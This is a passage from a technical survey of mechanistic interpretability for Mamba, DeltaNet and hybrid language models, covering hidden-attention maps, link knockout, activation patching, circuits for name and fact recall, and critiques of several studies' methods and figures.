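The same query now has a link of −0.48 to the first token. The second token created this link by erasing what the state held under its own key.

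Yang and colleagues also rewrite the state as a plain sum, $S_t = \sum_i k_i u_i^\top$, where $u_i$ is the correction that token $i$ makes to the value already stored under its key. In the example, $u_1 = v_1$ and $u_2 = v_2 - 0.6\,v_1$. The query (0, 1) has a weight of 0 on the first correction and 0.8 on the second, so the output is $0.8\,v_2 - 0.48\,v_1$, as before. The table of values has a link of −0.48 to the first token, while the table of corrections has no link to it. Both tables are exact, but a link is the weight on a token's value in one and on its correction in the other. A link in a delta-rule layer is therefore meaningful only if the researcher says which table it comes from.

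### Bringing in the convolution and the gate

So far the links start after Mamba's short convolution and end before its multiplicative gate. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extend them to cover both. The convolution's fixed weights form a small table of their own, and the gate rescales each row of the hidden-attention table. Between the convolution and the state update sits a nonlinear function called SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1:

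$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$$

They treat the sigmoid's value as one more fixed factor and multiply everything into a single table.

The additions matter in practice. Zimerman and colleagues used the tables of an image-classifying Mamba to pick out the pixels that belong to the main object. The complete table classified 79.6% of pixels correctly. Leaving out the convolution reduced this to 70.0%, leaving out the gate to 75.1%, and using hidden attention alone to 72.4%. Leaving out SiLU made little difference. They also masked parts of each image, starting with the most relevant, and the classifier's accuracy fell faster when their map ranked the parts than when the original hidden-attention map did. Both tests used images, so they don't measure how much the convolution contributes in a language model.

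Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, split each layer's output into one vector per source token, accounting for the convolution, the gate and the output projection. In the real layer, the convolution adds up contributions from four tokens and SiLU acts on the total, but LaTIM applies SiLU to each contribution separately. If two tokens contribute 2 and −2, the real layer computes SiLU(0) = 0, while LaTIM gets 1.76 and −0.24, which add up to 1.52. Zimerman and colleagues would instead multiply both contributions by sigmoid(0) = 0.5, giving 1 and −1, which add up to the correct value of 0.

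This approximation gets worse in deeper layers. In a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, the average error rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last. Pitorro and Treviso eliminated the approximation by removing this SiLU and training the model further. The changed model translated German into English almost as well as the original, with a quality score of 83.3 against 83.4. But the exact explanation applies to the changed model, not the original, and it still holds $A$, $B$, $C$ and the gate fixed.

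They tested their method, LaTIM, on tasks where people know which tokens should be linked.

- Copying. Small models learned to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so each copied token should have a link to its original. Pitorro and Treviso also counted links to the neighbouring tokens as correct, because the models' links were often slightly offset. For Mamba-2, LaTIM reached an average precision of 0.86, against 0.49 for plain hidden attention. For the original Mamba, the gap was much smaller, 0.41 against 0.36.
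- Translation. Human annotators had marked which German and English words correspond. In a small Mamba, the alignment error was 0.46 for LaTIM and 0.84 for hidden attention, using the best layer for each. When Pitorro and Treviso combined all layers into one map, LaTIM's error rose to 0.68. MambaLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network, did better at 0.50.
- Retrieval. A prompt gave different "magic numbers" for two names and asked for one of them. Mamba-2 answered with the wrong number. LaTIM's map highlighted the two numbers, while hidden attention also highlighted irrelevant words such as "mentioned".

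These results support including the operations around the state update, at least when reading one layer at a time. They are weaker evidence about causes, because a map can match human expectations without showing what the model would do if someone cut a link. The retrieval example suggests that the maps could help find errors, though it is only one prompt.

### When the gates depend on the tokens

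The most serious objection is that the links are defined only once the inputs are fixed. Mamba computes $A$, $B$ and $C$ from the tokens, so a token affects the output both through what it writes to the state and by changing these values, and the links measure only the first effect.

If the second token's $x$ rises from 1 to 2 in the three-token example, the table predicts that the output will rise by 3.2, because that token's link is 3.2. But suppose the new token also makes the layer forget more, so that $A_2$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while $B_2$ stays the same. The second token then contributes 3.2 more to the output, but the first contributes 3.2 less. The state after the second token is still $0.1 \times 5 + 2 \times 2 = 4.5$, so the output doesn't change.

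Within one layer, a token directly sets its own $A$, $B$ and $C$ and, through the convolution, influences those of the next three tokens. Through the layers below, it can influence the gates at every later position. A word like "not" might act mainly through the gates, changing what the model keeps or reads while contributing little content of its own.

Similarly, researchers often read a transformer's attention weights as if they were fixed. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, compared prompts such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions containing "not". They intervened separately on the last token's attention to words like "Spain" and on the information those words carry. The effect of these words came mainly from the changed attention weights, so an analysis that kept the weights fixed would have missed most of it.

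Hidden attention is still useful despite this objection, but its scope is limited. The table correctly divides one run's output among the contents of its tokens. Researchers can't use it to predict what happens when a token changes, because the new token may produce a different table. For that, they have to run the model on the changed input or use a method that also attributes part of the output to the gates.

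For Gated DeltaNet, Liang and colleagues divide each change in the state among the previous state, the key, the value, the retention gate and the write gate. In the three-token example, the same calculation assigns −3.2 to the second token's retention factor and +3.2 to its larger write, which correctly sum to 0. But the method's final scores are per token, so the second token would get a score of 0 even though it had two large effects that cancel. Seeing both effects would require keeping separate scores for the retention factor and the write.

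### Cutting links in Mamba

A more direct way to find out whether a link matters is to remove it. Endy and colleagues took a method called attention knockout, which other researchers had developed for transformers, and applied it to hidden attention. They set selected links to zero and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. (The misplaced index in their printed formula doesn't affect the idea, since the link becomes zero whatever its value was.)

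The experiments used 672 facts that all the tested models completed correctly, with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Each test cut the links from one group of tokens to the last token of the prompt in a window of nine consecutive layers, then moved the window through the network. The main comparison was between Mamba, Mamba-2, the larger Falcon-Mamba and the transformer GPT-2.

| Links cut to the last token | Mamba models | GPT-2 |
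|---|---|---|
| From the subject ("Beats Music") | Large drop in late-middle layers | Large drop in late-middle layers |
| From the relation ("is owned by") | Drop only in later layers, then a sharp rise near the end | Strong drop in early layers, fading later |
| From the first token | Little effect | Clear drop |
| From the last token itself | Sharp rise near the end in Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, but not Mamba-2 | Little effect |

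The result for the subject is the most robust. It appeared in every model at every size, and also in the Llama 3 and Mistral transformers that Endy and colleagues added later. Both architectures seem to move information about the subject to the last token at a similar stage, even though transformers use a cache and recurrent models use a fixed-size state. The relation results show that the similarity doesn't extend to the rest of the sentence.

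Endy and colleagues also compared the third of channels whose state fades slowest with the third whose state fades fastest. Cutting the subject's links only in the slow channels had nearly the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them only in the fast channels had almost no effect. The formula for $w_{t,s}$ gives reason to expect this, because a write in a fast-fading channel has mostly vanished by the end of the prompt. The result is therefore more useful as a check on the method than as a discovery about how Mamba stores facts.

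In the original Mamba, cutting the last token's link to itself raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, regardless of where it had started. Endy and colleagues traced the jump to the final layer but left its cause to future work. The choice of facts may be part of the reason. The models already gave the right answer to every prompt, so a change that made a model more confident in its first choice, right or wrong, would have had the same effect. Repeating the test on facts the model gets wrong would show whether the final layer suppresses correct answers.

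Knockout partly avoids the problem of fixed gates. Cutting a link in one layer leaves that layer's $A$, $B$ and $C$ unchanged, but the layers above receive a changed input and recompute their own. The measured effect therefore includes changes to the gates in later layers, but not the subject's influence on the gates in the layer where the link was cut. As with patching one layer's state, a small effect doesn't show that the information was unimportant, because it may have reached the last token another way, for example from the subject to "owned" in one layer and from "owned" to the last token in another.

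The nine-layer window makes the location somewhat uncertain. In the smallest Mamba, with 130 million parameters, nine layers are 37.5% of the network. Smaller windows gave weaker effects but the same overall pattern, so the late-middle location is probably right, but we can't narrow it down to a particular layer.

### From links to features

Links show where information came from but not what it was about. *Mambacoders* is one researcher's demonstration on a four-layer Mamba trained on simple children's stories. It combines hidden attention with features, which are directions in the model's internal values that stand for recognizable concepts.

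The features come from a transcoder, a wide network trained to imitate one part of the model while keeping most of its units at zero. Each unit is a feature. Its encoder vector determines when it is active, and it adds its decoder vector to the output. In transformers, researchers usually train transcoders on the feedforward layers, which don't move information between tokens. Mamba has no separate layer of this kind, so each transcoder here imitates a whole Mamba layer.

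To trace a feature back through an earlier layer, the method treats every channel as a separate attention head. The contribution of channel $c$ at token $s$ to a feature at token $t$ is

$$w_{t,s}^{(c)} \; x_s^{(c)} \; e^{(c)}$$

where $e^{(c)}$ is the part of the feature's encoder vector that belongs to channel $c$. The largest contributions show which channel carried the information and from which token. *Mambacoders* prints $w$ with the product that starts too early. Code that followed this formula would multiply every link by an extra $A_s$ and make it too small, by a different factor for each token, which could change the ranking.

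The example uses the prompt "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so". The model's top prediction is "hungry", whereas for "I'm so" alone it is "excited". Feature 3498, a food feature in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0), is active on the last token of the longer prompt but not the shorter one. Tracing back from this feature leads to channel 920 in layer 0, which carries information from "eat", and then to the embedding of "eat". This gives a short, readable path from "eat" through one channel and the food feature to the prediction "hungry".

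The evidence for the feature is good. Turning it on artificially in the short prompt changed the top prediction from "excited" to "hungry". With the feature on, stories that began "Once Upon a Time" turned to dinners, kitchens and baking. The evidence for the path is weaker because it rests on the attribution score alone. Setting channel 920's link from "eat" to zero, as in Mamba Knockout, would test whether the feature depends on that link.

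The treatment of the convolution and the gate is also rough. For each token and channel, the method divides the value after the operation by the value before it and multiplies the trace by this ratio. This works for the gate if one takes the gate's value as given. For the convolution, it assigns the whole output to the current token. Suppose a channel has a value of 0.1 at "eat" and the convolution adds 1.9 from the previous word, giving 2. The ratio is 20, and the method assigns the whole 2 to "eat". The author calls this a "brute approximation" and argues that it holds when most of the mixing between tokens happens in the state update. The image experiments by Zimerman and colleagues give some reason to doubt that, since leaving out the convolution hurt their maps more than leaving out the gate.

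The transcoder receives only the current token's input, but the Mamba layer it imitates also uses information from earlier tokens through its state. The transcoder can't reproduce that information unless the current input contains some sign of it. The trace therefore has to switch to hidden attention whenever it moves between tokens, and it can't separate processing within a token from movement between tokens in the layer where the feature is active. The author found this a minor issue in practice because most movement between tokens happens before the last layer.

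So far, the path is a step-specific circuit from the fourth token of one prompt to its last. The feature has worked in other texts, but the link hasn't been tested on them. If channel 920 also carried "eat" from other positions and over other distances, and did the same for words such as "dinner", the path could become a step-shared account of how this small model retains the information that a story is about food.

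## Circuits found in Mamba language models

The path from "eat" to "hungry" covers one prompt in a four-layer model. In 2024, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso became the first to look for circuits in Mamba, and they described a fuller one. They studied indirect object identification in the 370-million-parameter model and found a layer that the answer has to pass through. They also worked out how names get into that layer's state, but not how the layer selects the right name.

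### The three-name task

They chose this model because it is the smallest Mamba that does the task well, getting about 96% of their prompts right. All the prompts follow the pattern of the necklace example, with three names in the first sentence and two of them repeated in the second. Prompts with two names gave misleading results because the task was too easy.

Each corrupted prompt differs from the original in one name, and this change always alters the right answer. If each name is represented by a letter, there are five kinds of corruption.

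| Name changed | Original prompt | Answer | Corrupted prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | CAB, AB | C | DAB, AB | D |
| Second | ACB, AB | C | ADB, AB | D |
| Third | ABC, AB | C | ABD, AB | D |
| Fourth | ABC, AC | B | ABC, BC | A |
| Fifth | ABC, AB | C | ABC, AC | B |

Changing one of the first three names replaces the answer with a new name. If the fourth or fifth name changes instead, the first sentence stays the same, so the model can get the new answer only by comparing the two sentences.

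### Finding layer 39

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first patched the input of one layer at one token at a time. They averaged the effects over 80 prompts separately for each of the five corruptions, since each affects different tokens. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects.

They then removed whole layers by setting their outputs to zero. The intact model assigns the correct name 83% of the total probability it gives to the names in the original and corrupted prompts. It needed both layer 0 and layer 39, while most other layers mattered much less. By repeatedly removing the layer whose loss did the least harm, they could remove about half the network with little loss of accuracy. GPT-2 small was similarly robust.

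A layer can be essential because it moves information between tokens or because it processes each token on its own. To separate these roles, the researchers fed values from the corrupted prompt into the convolutions of all 48 layers, and through them into the states. They then restored layers one by one, each time choosing the layer that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They repeated this for every combination of corruption and sentence template.

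Layer 39 was always the first layer restored, and every final set also included layer 15. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, so it seems to work mainly on individual tokens, even though the model can't do the task without it.

This is strong evidence that layer 39 moves the answer between tokens. However, the search restores the best layer at each step, so it finds only one small set of layers that works, and there may be others. Like any resampling method, it can also miss a layer that passes on information the two prompts share, such as their sentence structure.

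### How names enter the state

To find which tokens' writes persist in layer 39's state, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso compared each token's write with the state at later tokens using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The writes that persisted came one token after each name. In "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went", for example, the write for Isaac would come at the comma.

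Layer 39's own convolution, rather than an earlier layer, moves "Isaac" forward to the comma. The researchers patched each token's contribution to the convolution separately and found that the effect came from the previous token. They don't know why the layer does this. The same shift occurs with other entities, and when a name spans several tokens, it occurs after the first one.

They also found that the convolution's weight for the oldest of its four tokens is always zero in this model, probably because of a bug in the training code. The convolution therefore reaches back two tokens instead of three.

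Next, they tried to change the answer by editing names inside the layer. For each name in each position, they averaged the input to the state update at the token after the name, using 50 to 100 examples. To change Isaac to John, for example, they subtracted Isaac's average and added John's. The model then preferred the new name more than 95% of the time. Replacing the whole vector with John's average worked less well.

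Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the layer represents names linearly, as directions that one can add and subtract. The edit shows this for the input to the state update. It is less direct evidence about the state itself, because that input also determines the step size and how the layer reads the state at the same token.

The averages from the first three positions were interchangeable. Lauren's average from the third position also worked in the first, as expected if the layer writes a new name in the same form at every step. This is the study's best evidence that the mechanism is shared across steps, although another part of the model might be correcting for the wrong position.

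Averages from the fourth and fifth positions were much less compatible with the others. Names in those positions are repeats, so layer 39 seems to receive repeated names in a different form from new ones. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso argue that the layer's convolution can't make this distinction, because its short window doesn't separate the fifth name from the third. Some earlier layer must therefore have moved information between the sentences, and it's unclear how much of the task is left for layer 39.

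A linear state could finish the job by cancellation. Suppose each name has its own direction, a first mention writes +1 and a repeat writes −1. If we ignore fading, the state at the end of the prompt is

- Isaac: $1 - 1 = 0$
- Lucas: $1$
- Lauren: $1 - 1 = 0$

and the read returns Lucas. This would explain why repeated names look different. But the state might also store the repeats in separate directions and leave the comparison to a later layer. The published experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities. Checking whether a repeat's write points against the write of the first mention would be a good start.

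Patching the layer's state had an effect at every token from the name to the end of the prompt, while patching its output mattered only at the last token. The layer thus carries the names in its state and outputs the information the task needs at the last token.

### What the automatic search returned

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then searched for the rest of the circuit automatically. They used edge attribution patching to find the smallest set of edges that reached 85% accuracy. They then split each layer into its convolution weights, its state update and the branch that feeds the gate, and ran ACDC on the resulting graph. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.84 and answered 88% of new prompts correctly. Accuracy rose because they set the threshold so low that most of the edges ACDC removed had been hurting performance. They also found the one-token shift in layer 39 again.

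A second search scored each edge separately at each token. Almost every earlier layer sends information to layer 39 at all five names. From layer 39, edges at the last token lead to layers 43, 45, 46 and 47 and to the output. The search also kept some of the layer's edges at earlier tokens, but removing them all only lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.8%.

Without the embedding, layer 0 and layer 39, the graph is small enough to read, but it doesn't explain much. Layer 31, for instance, receives the fifth name from layer 29 and passes it to layer 34. It is part of what Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call a complex circuit, along with layers 28, 32, 33, 34 and 40. They don't say what any of these layers does with the names, what layer 15 contributes, or how later layers turn layer 39's output into a word.

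The automatic circuit is step-specific because its edges belong to particular positions in a fixed template. A prompt with four friends would require new edges, but the account of how layer 39 stores a new name should still apply.

### Where Mamba recalls facts

Facts are as easy to locate in Mamba as names. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) gave the 2.8-billion-parameter model prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played". Replacing Jordan with Pelé changes the answer from basketball to soccer. They ran the Pelé prompt and restored one value at a time from the Jordan run. A large effect means that restoring that value alone is enough to change the answer back to basketball.

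Across 400 facts, restoring the residual stream recovered the answer at two sites: the last token of the subject in early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in later layers. Up to layer 46, restoring the subject token had a strong effect and restoring the last prompt token had very little. After that layer, restoring the last prompt token recovered the answer completely. Transformers show the same two sites, but the shift between them is less abrupt.

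The roles of the components inside Mamba's layers are harder to tell apart. In transformers, the feedforward layers have strong effects at the subject but not at the end of the prompt, which suggests that they look up the fact and attention then moves it. Mamba has no separate feedforward layers. Like attention, the output of its state update has strong effects only at the end of the prompt, but Sharma and colleagues found no component with strong effects only at the subject.

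They also restored the residual stream at the subject while blocking one component at a time. Blocking the output projection did the most damage. Everything a layer computes must pass through this projection, so this result was expected and doesn't show that the projection stores the fact.

Sharma and colleagues then edited facts with ROME, a method that makes a small, targeted change to one weight matrix. An edit might make the model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". They scored edits by whether they worked, still worked when the prompt was rephrased, and left similar facts unchanged. Across 2,000 edits, editing any of a layer's three projection matrices could score highly, over a range of early and middle layers. If edits can succeed in so many places, a successful edit is weak evidence that the old fact was stored there. Earlier research on transformers had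 found that the places patching identifies aren't always the best ones to edit.

### Binding a key to its value

Small models trained on artificial tasks let researchers study more closely how Mamba stores information. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) uses associative recall, a task in which a model reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" and then "C", and has to answer "3".

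In one strategy, called induction, a model can attach each key to its value as soon as the value appears, and a later layer then looks up the pair. In the other, a single layer does the whole task and produces the answer when the query arrives. To distinguish these strategies, Arora and colleagues corrupted the key, then restored the second layer's input at one token. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for their largest models, with 32 key-value pairs in each text.

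| Model | Original | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, uses the same strategy as full attention. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the first layer already moves the answer to the query position.

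Arora and colleagues then examined Mamba's first layer. In nine of the ten trained models that performed reasonably well, the short convolution carried each key forward to the position of the next key. After "A 2 C", the convolution's output at "C" therefore contains both "A" and "2", and the state can store them together. When the convolution covered only the current token, Mamba didn't learn the task at all.

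Mamba computes each write to the state from the convolution's output at a single token, so a key and its value must be together at one token before they can enter the state as a pair. The name shift in layer 39 may have a similar purpose, but it isn't obvious what the layer would be pairing a name with.

The mechanism also depends on the task. Arora and colleagues designed a second task in which related symbols can be any distance apart, much as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by". Mamba learned this task even without its convolution, by attaching keys to values as attention does. It reached 93.4%, slightly better than Based. A circuit found on one retrieval task may therefore not explain how the same architecture handles another.

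### Gather and aggregate heads

Full-size models face a similar retrieval problem in multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where they have to match the correct option to its letter. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced this ability to a few heads. A head here means any unit that moves information between tokens. In Mamba it is a single channel, and in Mamba-2 it is a group of channels that decay at the same rate.

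The mechanism has two stages. A gather head collects each option, such as "B. Access Point", into the line break that ends it. At the end of the prompt, an aggregate head in a later layer then reads these line breaks and picks out the right one. In a pruned version of the transformer Llama 3.1 8B, disabling either head lowered accuracy from 66% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Scores on knowledge tests that don't require a letter hardly changed.

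Bick and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in two recurrent models, Falcon-Mamba and Llamba. They pruned each model, kept only the suspected heads in its last two layers, and used hidden attention to delete every link those heads shouldn't need. A gather head could read only within an option, and an aggregate head could read only the line breaks. They report that the models still matched the accuracy of the unmodified versions, although their own figures for the pruned models are slightly less favourable.

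| Model | Aggregate heads kept | Share of full MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (transformer) | 1 | 98% |
| Llamba 8B (Mamba-2) | 2 | 95% |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B (Mamba) | 4 | 86% |

Falcon-Mamba is a more convincing case than Llamba. Llamba's developers trained it to imitate Llama 3.1 8B, so it's not surprising that its gather and aggregate heads appear in the same two layers as Llama's.

The recurrent heads are less precise than attention heads. Their links reach tokens next to the line breaks as well as the line breaks themselves, which probably adds noise. To measure the effect on performance, Bick and colleagues trained each layer of a Llamba model separately to imitate the matching Llama layer, then put the layers together. The resulting model scored 33% on MMLU, against 67% for Llama. Putting Llama's layer 17 back raised the score to 50%, and putting back only one head from that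 layer raised it to 44%. Most other layers made little difference or lowered the score. One layer therefore accounts for about half of the gap, but Bick and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the retrieval gap between transformers and recurrent models lies in "just a few heads".

The two-stage mechanism seems to contradict Arora and colleagues' finding that Mamba retrieves within one layer. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to the shallow models and artificial data used in that study. The task with variable distances suggests a more specific reason. A four-token convolution can pair neighbouring symbols, but many answer options are too long for its window, so another layer has to gather them first. Arora and colleagues also suggest that their result may explain the mechanism Bick and colleagues found.

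### Patching a model with both kinds of layer

Hybrid models need a version of patching that works in both kinds of layer. In an attention layer, one can calculate what a group of tokens contributes by multiplying their values by their attention weights. Gated DeltaNet stores no such weights. For their study of negation in Qwen3.5-9B, Yoon and colleagues therefore adapted the method:

1. Run the layer with the value vectors of only one group of tokens, such as "the capital of", taken after the short convolution. Keep all queries, keys and gates as they were.
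2. Scale the result by the normalization factor from the full run, so that the groups' contributions still add up to the layer's real output.
3. Subtract this contribution and add the corresponding one from the paired prompt, with or without "not".

The method works because the output is linear in the values. It attributes each part of the output to the token whose value produced it, so it has the weakness described earlier for delta-rule layers. If "not" erases part of what "Spain" wrote, the method counts the change as part of the contribution from "Spain".

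The same study shows how hard it is to compare effects across architectures. Yoon and colleagues averaged the difference that negation makes to the residual stream at the last token, then subtracted this average from negated prompts. At layer 24, this restored the original answer in 41.8% of cases in the transformer Gemma 3 12B, but only 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen's recurrent layers don't necessarily explain the gap, because the subtraction had almost no effect at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has no recurrent layers, and the best layer differed from model to model.

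### Who does the retrieving in a hybrid

In hybrid models, attention seems to take over the precise part of retrieval. Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B at the last token only and left all its Mamba-2 layers intact. The model's MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its score on knowledge tests stayed at about 70%.

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, found an even stronger effect in two other hybrid families, RecurrentGemma and Jamba. Retrieval accuracy fell to 0% without attention but remained almost perfect with only 15% of the attention heads. They conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention and that hybrids work as separate specialized modules.

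That conclusion is too strong, because removing attention would also reduce retrieval to zero if attention looked up the answer using a query that the recurrent layers helped to build. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) gives one reason to doubt the conclusion. It describes a small Llama model in which the researchers kept the 20 attention heads most important for retrieval and converted the other 492 to state-space heads. Eleven of the 20 proved critical for retrieval, but so did five of the state-space heads.

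According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (November 2026), softmax attention performs the retrieval in hybrid models, and the recurrent layers help determine what it retrieves. The representation they use for this and the underlying computation carry over between models with Gated DeltaNet and models with Mamba-2. In larger models, the computation is spread over several blocks. The division between attention and recurrent layers is consistent with the memory-swap experiment by Afendulev and colleagues, in which attention supplied the content of the answer and the recurrent state determined its language.

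*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that steering, another kind of intervention, also works mainly through the attention layers in two hybrid models. Steering adds a vector to a model's internal values to change its behaviour. But this result may only mean that a fixed vector has its clearest effect in attention layers. A recurrent layer that builds a different query for every prompt would be hard to steer this way, however much the model relied on it.

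*Beyond State Capacity* (2026) examines query-first retrieval, where the question comes before the text, so the model can look for the answer as it processes the text. Mamba can fail even in this setting, although the size of its state isn't the limiting factor.

### From a bottleneck to a mechanism

All these studies find the important layers or heads fairly easily. Saying what the state inside them does is much harder, as two studies from 2026 illustrate.

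Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, report a bottleneck in layer 20 of the 24-layer, 130-million-parameter Mamba. They decomposed each layer's parameters and found that entropy, a measure of how widely the model's use of them was spread, peaked at layer 20. Ablating that layer also changed the model's output far more than ablating its neighbours, with a KL divergence of 813 against 1.0. They then multiplied selected activations in the layer by 5 or 2. They report that this change, adapted to each model, improved seven state-space models by an average of 8.27% over six benchmarks.

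The ablation suggests that layer 20 matters, but the rest of the argument has serious weaknesses.

- Mohan and colleagues describe the bottleneck as a small number of dominant subspaces. But they classified 668 of the layer's 768 subspaces as sensitive and amplified 590 of them, which is most of the layer.
- They give Mamba's average improvement as 23.32% and its largest as 17.5%, on the instruction-following test IFEval. An average can't be larger than the largest value, unless the two figures use different units. Their comparison of layers shows no improvement on IFEval at all: accuracy is 72.5% both without steering and with steering at layer 20.
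- The "long-context" tests use short texts. One cuts its inputs to 256 tokens and another uses 100.
- To confirm the bottleneck, they trained a redesigned model called Stable-Mamba, which did better. But it combines seven changes, and they didn't test them separately, so the improvement may have nothing to do with layer 20.

Mohan and colleagues' main measurement is confusing because their conference slides equate low entropy with a bottleneck, yet they identify layer 20 by its high entropy. The slides also list a bottleneck for each size of Mamba, at 83% to 90% of the network's depth. In the 370-million-parameter model it is layer 40, next to the layer that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found by patching, though this may well be a coincidence. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model it is layer 53, several layers after the handover that Sharma and colleagues observed.

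Steering can work even when nobody knows what the state contains. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, recorded the states that two instructions produced in RWKV-v5, one to use French and one to write in English. They added half the difference to the state just before the model's reply, and the model wrote a story about dogs in French. Steering through the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because a change in the residual stream already alters the state. The experiment shows that the state can carry the choice of language, but it doesn't identify which entries carry it or how later layers use them.

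*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether finding an important set of heads amounts to finding the circuit. It examines heads in Mamba-2 whose step size rises at the start of a text. Jiang and Zhang found 254 such heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter model, about 5% of the total. Removing them reduced the model's success at finding a fact hidden in a 1,024-token text from 30 out of 30 to zero. Removing a random set of the same size did not cause such a drop.

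Jiang and Zhang then chose a second set of 254 heads, those with the highest activations. It shared only 13 heads with the first set, which would be considered the circuit by the usual standards. The table shows how much removing each set raised the model's loss, compared with removing random heads. Loss is measured in nats, and an increase of 1 nat means that the model gives the correct next token about 2.7 times less probability.

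| Heads removed | First tokens of a text | Line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by step size | +1.70 | +6.79 |
| Chosen by highest activation | +2.40 | +7.34 |
| Only in the step-size set | +0.82 | +6.58 |
| Only in the highest-activation set | −0.16 | +1.68 |

For line breaks, each set still matters without the shared heads, so neither can be the whole circuit. The evidence is weaker for the first tokens of a text, because the 13 shared heads account for all of the highest-activation set's effect. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the shared heads again mattered on their own. Removing the heads unique to the highest-activation set caused clear damage, while removing those unique to the step-size set caused less damage than removing random heads.

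Jiang and Zhang had chosen the heads by their step sizes, so they also changed the step sizes directly. The loss changed by at most 0.16 nats, compared with 1.5 to 7.3 nats when they removed the heads' output. The signal used to identify the heads therefore seems to have little to do with why they matter. However, the intervention removed only the part of the step size that depends on the input and left each head's learned default in place.

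They found a closer match between signal and effect in the original Mamba, where every channel has its own step size. They suspect the match is weaker in Mamba-2 because many channels share one step size, but their experiments don't isolate this cause. Even in the original Mamba, removing a different set of channels with equally large step-size signals also destroyed retrieval.

Their proposed check takes little compute. It involves choosing the components in two different ways, then removing those that only one method selected. Layer 39 would be a good place to try it, because Ensign and Garriga-Alonso treated the layer's 2,048-channel state as a whole. The check could show whether one particular group of channels carries the names or whether several groups do.

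## What a state holds after many writes

Layer 39's state contains more than the names in the prompt. After 100 tokens, it is a sum of 100 writes, many of them partly faded. To explain what one write does, a researcher has to know how the layer retrieves a single item from this sum and when it fails to.

### Overlap and fading

Linear attention is the simplest case because it never removes a write (*Gated DeltaNet-2*, 2026). A read is exact only if the query is orthogonal to every key except the right one. Otherwise, the other values interfere, each in proportion to its key's overlap with the query (*Triadic Linear Attention*, 2026).

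The delta rule removes some of this interference, but according to *Direct access attention* (2026) it doesn't add capacity, because the new write goes into the same matrix. The rule also makes a write harder to define, since each token adds only a correction to what the state already returns. In the equations that *PACE* (2026) uses, a token adds nothing if the faded state already returns the token's full value, so the same key and value can change the state a lot in one text and not at all in another.

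Fading favours recent writes, which helps when a later fact replaces an earlier one. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) warns that this preference produces the wrong answer when the earlier fact is still correct.

Real models can remember the oldest items in a list better than some later ones. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave two Mamba models lists of statements such as "Mike likes Todd" and asked about one of them. The models did best on statements at the beginning and end of the list. Fading at a constant rate would explain only the advantage at the end. In *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, Huang, Sarabia and colleagues show that a Mamba layer can counteract the decay of its memory by varying how fast it fades.

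### A circuit for recall

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of how Mamba finds an item in its state. The task is again associative recall, in which the model sees the pairs "A 6 B 3 C 7" and then the query "C", and has to answer "7". The circuit is for a one-layer Mamba simplified to a short convolution followed by linear attention, with no gate, nonlinear functions or fading.

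1. Pair. The layer makes two copies of each token's vector. The convolution replaces the first copy with the previous token and leaves the second alone. At "7", the layer therefore has both "C" and "7".
2. Store. The layer uses the previous token as the key and the current token as the value, and adds the pair to the state.
3. Match. The current token also serves as the query, which the read compares with all the stored keys.
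4. Answer. The output projection keeps only the value from each match, and the model converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Together, these steps compute

$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau\, \langle x_{\tau-1},\, x_t \rangle$$

where $x_\tau$ is the token at step $\tau$ and the angle brackets measure how well the stored key matches the query. Suppose first that the vectors are one-hot, meaning each has a 1 in the place for its own token and zeros elsewhere. Two such vectors have a match of 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ.

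| Token | What the layer stores | Match with the query C |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing, since no token came before | |
| 6 | 6 under A | 0 |
| B | B under 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 under B | 0 |
| C | C under 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 under C | 1 |
| C (query) | C under 7 | 0 |

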